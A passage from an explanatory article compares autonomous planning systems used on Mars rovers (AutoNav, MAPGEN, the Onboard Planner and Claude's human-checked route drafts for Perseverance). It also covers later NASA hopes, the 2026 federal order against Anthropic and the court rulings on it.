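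Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, carried the first version of AutoNav. According to JPL's *MER Surface Navigation*, it got Spirit to the Columbia Hills 50% faster. In their first 18 months, the two rovers covered roughly 30% of their distance with the help of autonomous technologies. JPL puts AutoNav's share over their whole missions at 5%. The 30% may be much higher because it includes drives in which a rover used its cameras only to measure how far it had slipped.

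JPL also lists global path planning among the abilities Opportunity demonstrated. This generally means that software looks for a route to a distant goal instead of only choosing the next safe step. So even choosing a longer path was not entirely new for a computer on Mars, although people still set the goal.

A program called MAPGEN helped plan Spirit's and Opportunity's activities from 2004. NASA's Ames Research Center developed it with JPL, and it ran on Earth. Operators entered the pictures, measurements and drives they wanted, and MAPGEN proposed a schedule that kept within limits such as available power. They could then move an activity, and the program would adjust the rest of the plan to avoid conflicts.

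MAPGEN is probably the closest precedent for Claude in how people used it, since in both cases software on Earth drafted a plan and people revised it before sending anything to Mars. But MAPGEN scheduled the activities, while the rover planners chose the route of each drive.

Perseverance has a scheduling program on board, the Onboard Planner. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, call it AI and date its first use to 5 October 2023. Before then, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had set beforehand, so it could end up waiting if a task finished early. The Onboard Planner adjusts the schedule as it goes, based on how long tasks actually last and current conditions on Mars.

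The software also decides when to do many of the tasks that use a lot of energy, such as keeping the rover warm at night, according to JPL. The power it saves can go to more science or a longer drive. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. JPL and Anthropic have given no comparable result for Claude, only the engineers' estimate of the time it could save.

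That article's title shows how easily these firsts can overlap. An AI was already planning on Mars two years before the Claude drives, if "planning" means scheduling. The table shows how the systems differ.

| System | Where it ran | What it planned | First used on a Mars mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | On the rover | The path around nearby obstacles | 2004 |
| MAPGEN | On Earth | Which activities to do in a sol, and when | 2004 |
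| Onboard Planner | On the rover | When to do activities, adjusted during the sol | 2023 |
| Claude | On Earth | Waypoints and driving commands | 2025 |

The December drives were the first known time a rover on another planet drove a route that a general-purpose AI model had mostly drafted, along with the commands to follow it. People prepared the task, checked the draft and made small changes before the rover set off.

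### What JPL and NASA hope for

The test fitted JPL's plans for its new Rover Operations Center. One of the center's main aims is to make rovers and other surface vehicles more autonomous through partnerships with AI and space companies. Leaders from both industries toured JPL at the opening and heard about different levels of partnership. JPL therefore had a reason to present the drives favorably, as did Anthropic, which sells access to Claude.

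Jennifer Trosper, who manages the center's programme, said a small team had spent three weeks applying generative AI to a few tasks in rover operations and had found many opportunities. JPL does not say whether route planning was one of those tasks.

In the January announcement, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that such technologies could help missions work more efficiently, handle difficult terrain and do more science as they travel farther from Earth. The two drives are relevant mainly to efficiency, because the AutoNav system handled the response to terrain.

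Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL who works on Perseverance, sees promise for generative AI in recognising terrain, working out where a rover is, and choosing and following a safe path. She expects it to help with kilometre-scale drives while reducing operators' workload, and to search large numbers of rover images for features that might interest scientists.

Claude did only some of this in the December drives: it recognised terrain from orbit and chose waypoints. Perseverance also could not drive a kilometre in one sol, however good the route was. At the average speed of the second drive, that distance would take more than ten hours. Even at top speed without stopping, it would take 6.6 hours, and the longest driving time the team planned for one sol in the 2022 campaign was 4.25 hours. Verma's hope is more realistic for plans that cover several sols, or for faster rovers.

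Matt Wallace, who heads JPL's Exploration Systems Office, imagines AI aboard rovers, helicopters and drones, trained on the knowledge of NASA's engineers, scientists and astronauts. He calls this essential for a permanent human presence on the Moon. Anthropic looks further ahead to probes that could explore the oceans beneath the ice of moons such as Europa and Titan without waiting for instructions.

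These ideas involve a different use of AI from the one JPL tested. Claude drafted the routes on Earth, and the commands took as long as usual to reach Mars. A probe on Europa would need a model that could run on its onboard computer with little power, and nobody could correct a mistake in time. AutoNav and the Onboard Planner are closer precedents because they already make decisions on Mars.

### The federal order

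On 27 February 2026, four weeks after JPL's announcement, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order resulted from a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude and was unrelated to the rover.

NASA said it would comply within the six months allowed for phasing out the products, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. NASA's 2025 list of its AI uses included two chatbots based on Claude. Goddard Space Flight Center was testing one for editing documents and explaining code, and Langley Research Center planned to use the other for sensitive but unclassified information. FedScoop does not mention the rover test, but these lists leave out most research and development, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the order affected the test.

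On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). Her decision restored the earlier situation but did not require agencies to use Claude, and they could still stop using it for other lawful reasons.

Lin ruled against the government on 27 August, in the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that NASA had ended at least some access to Anthropic's services around the time of the president's order, but she decided one of the claims in NASA's favour because the evidence did not show that the agency had made a final decision. Lin cited news reports from around April that NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. If the reports were right, at least part of the agency was using the company's technology again within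 about two months.

An appeal ruling in September concerned the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a security risk, not the order to agencies such as NASA.

It is unclear whether the rover team at JPL lost access to Claude for a few weeks, for longer, or not at all. Caltech runs JPL for NASA, so an order to federal agencies may not have applied to the laboratory directly. But NASA could have passed the order on to its contractors or cut off access through its own systems.

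### Route planning since then

There is little sign that AI-drafted routes have become routine. In August 2026, Loupia wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. This could refer to further tests or to the December drives.

In October, when Perseverance broke Opportunity's distance record, JPL described AutoNav as finding its way between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". JPL would probably have put it differently if Claude had been drafting most routes by then. But the description is general and does not rule out occasional help from Claude, and JPL might still say that planners had selected the waypoints if they had approved an AI's draft.

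Mark Maimone, deputy chief of the team that operates the rover, described other improvements on that occasion. The newest software lets Perseverance steer less and check its position against orbital maps during a drive. Next, he wants the rover to cope with glare in its navigation cameras, which forces it to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading towards the Sun. Solving that would give it more hours to drive.
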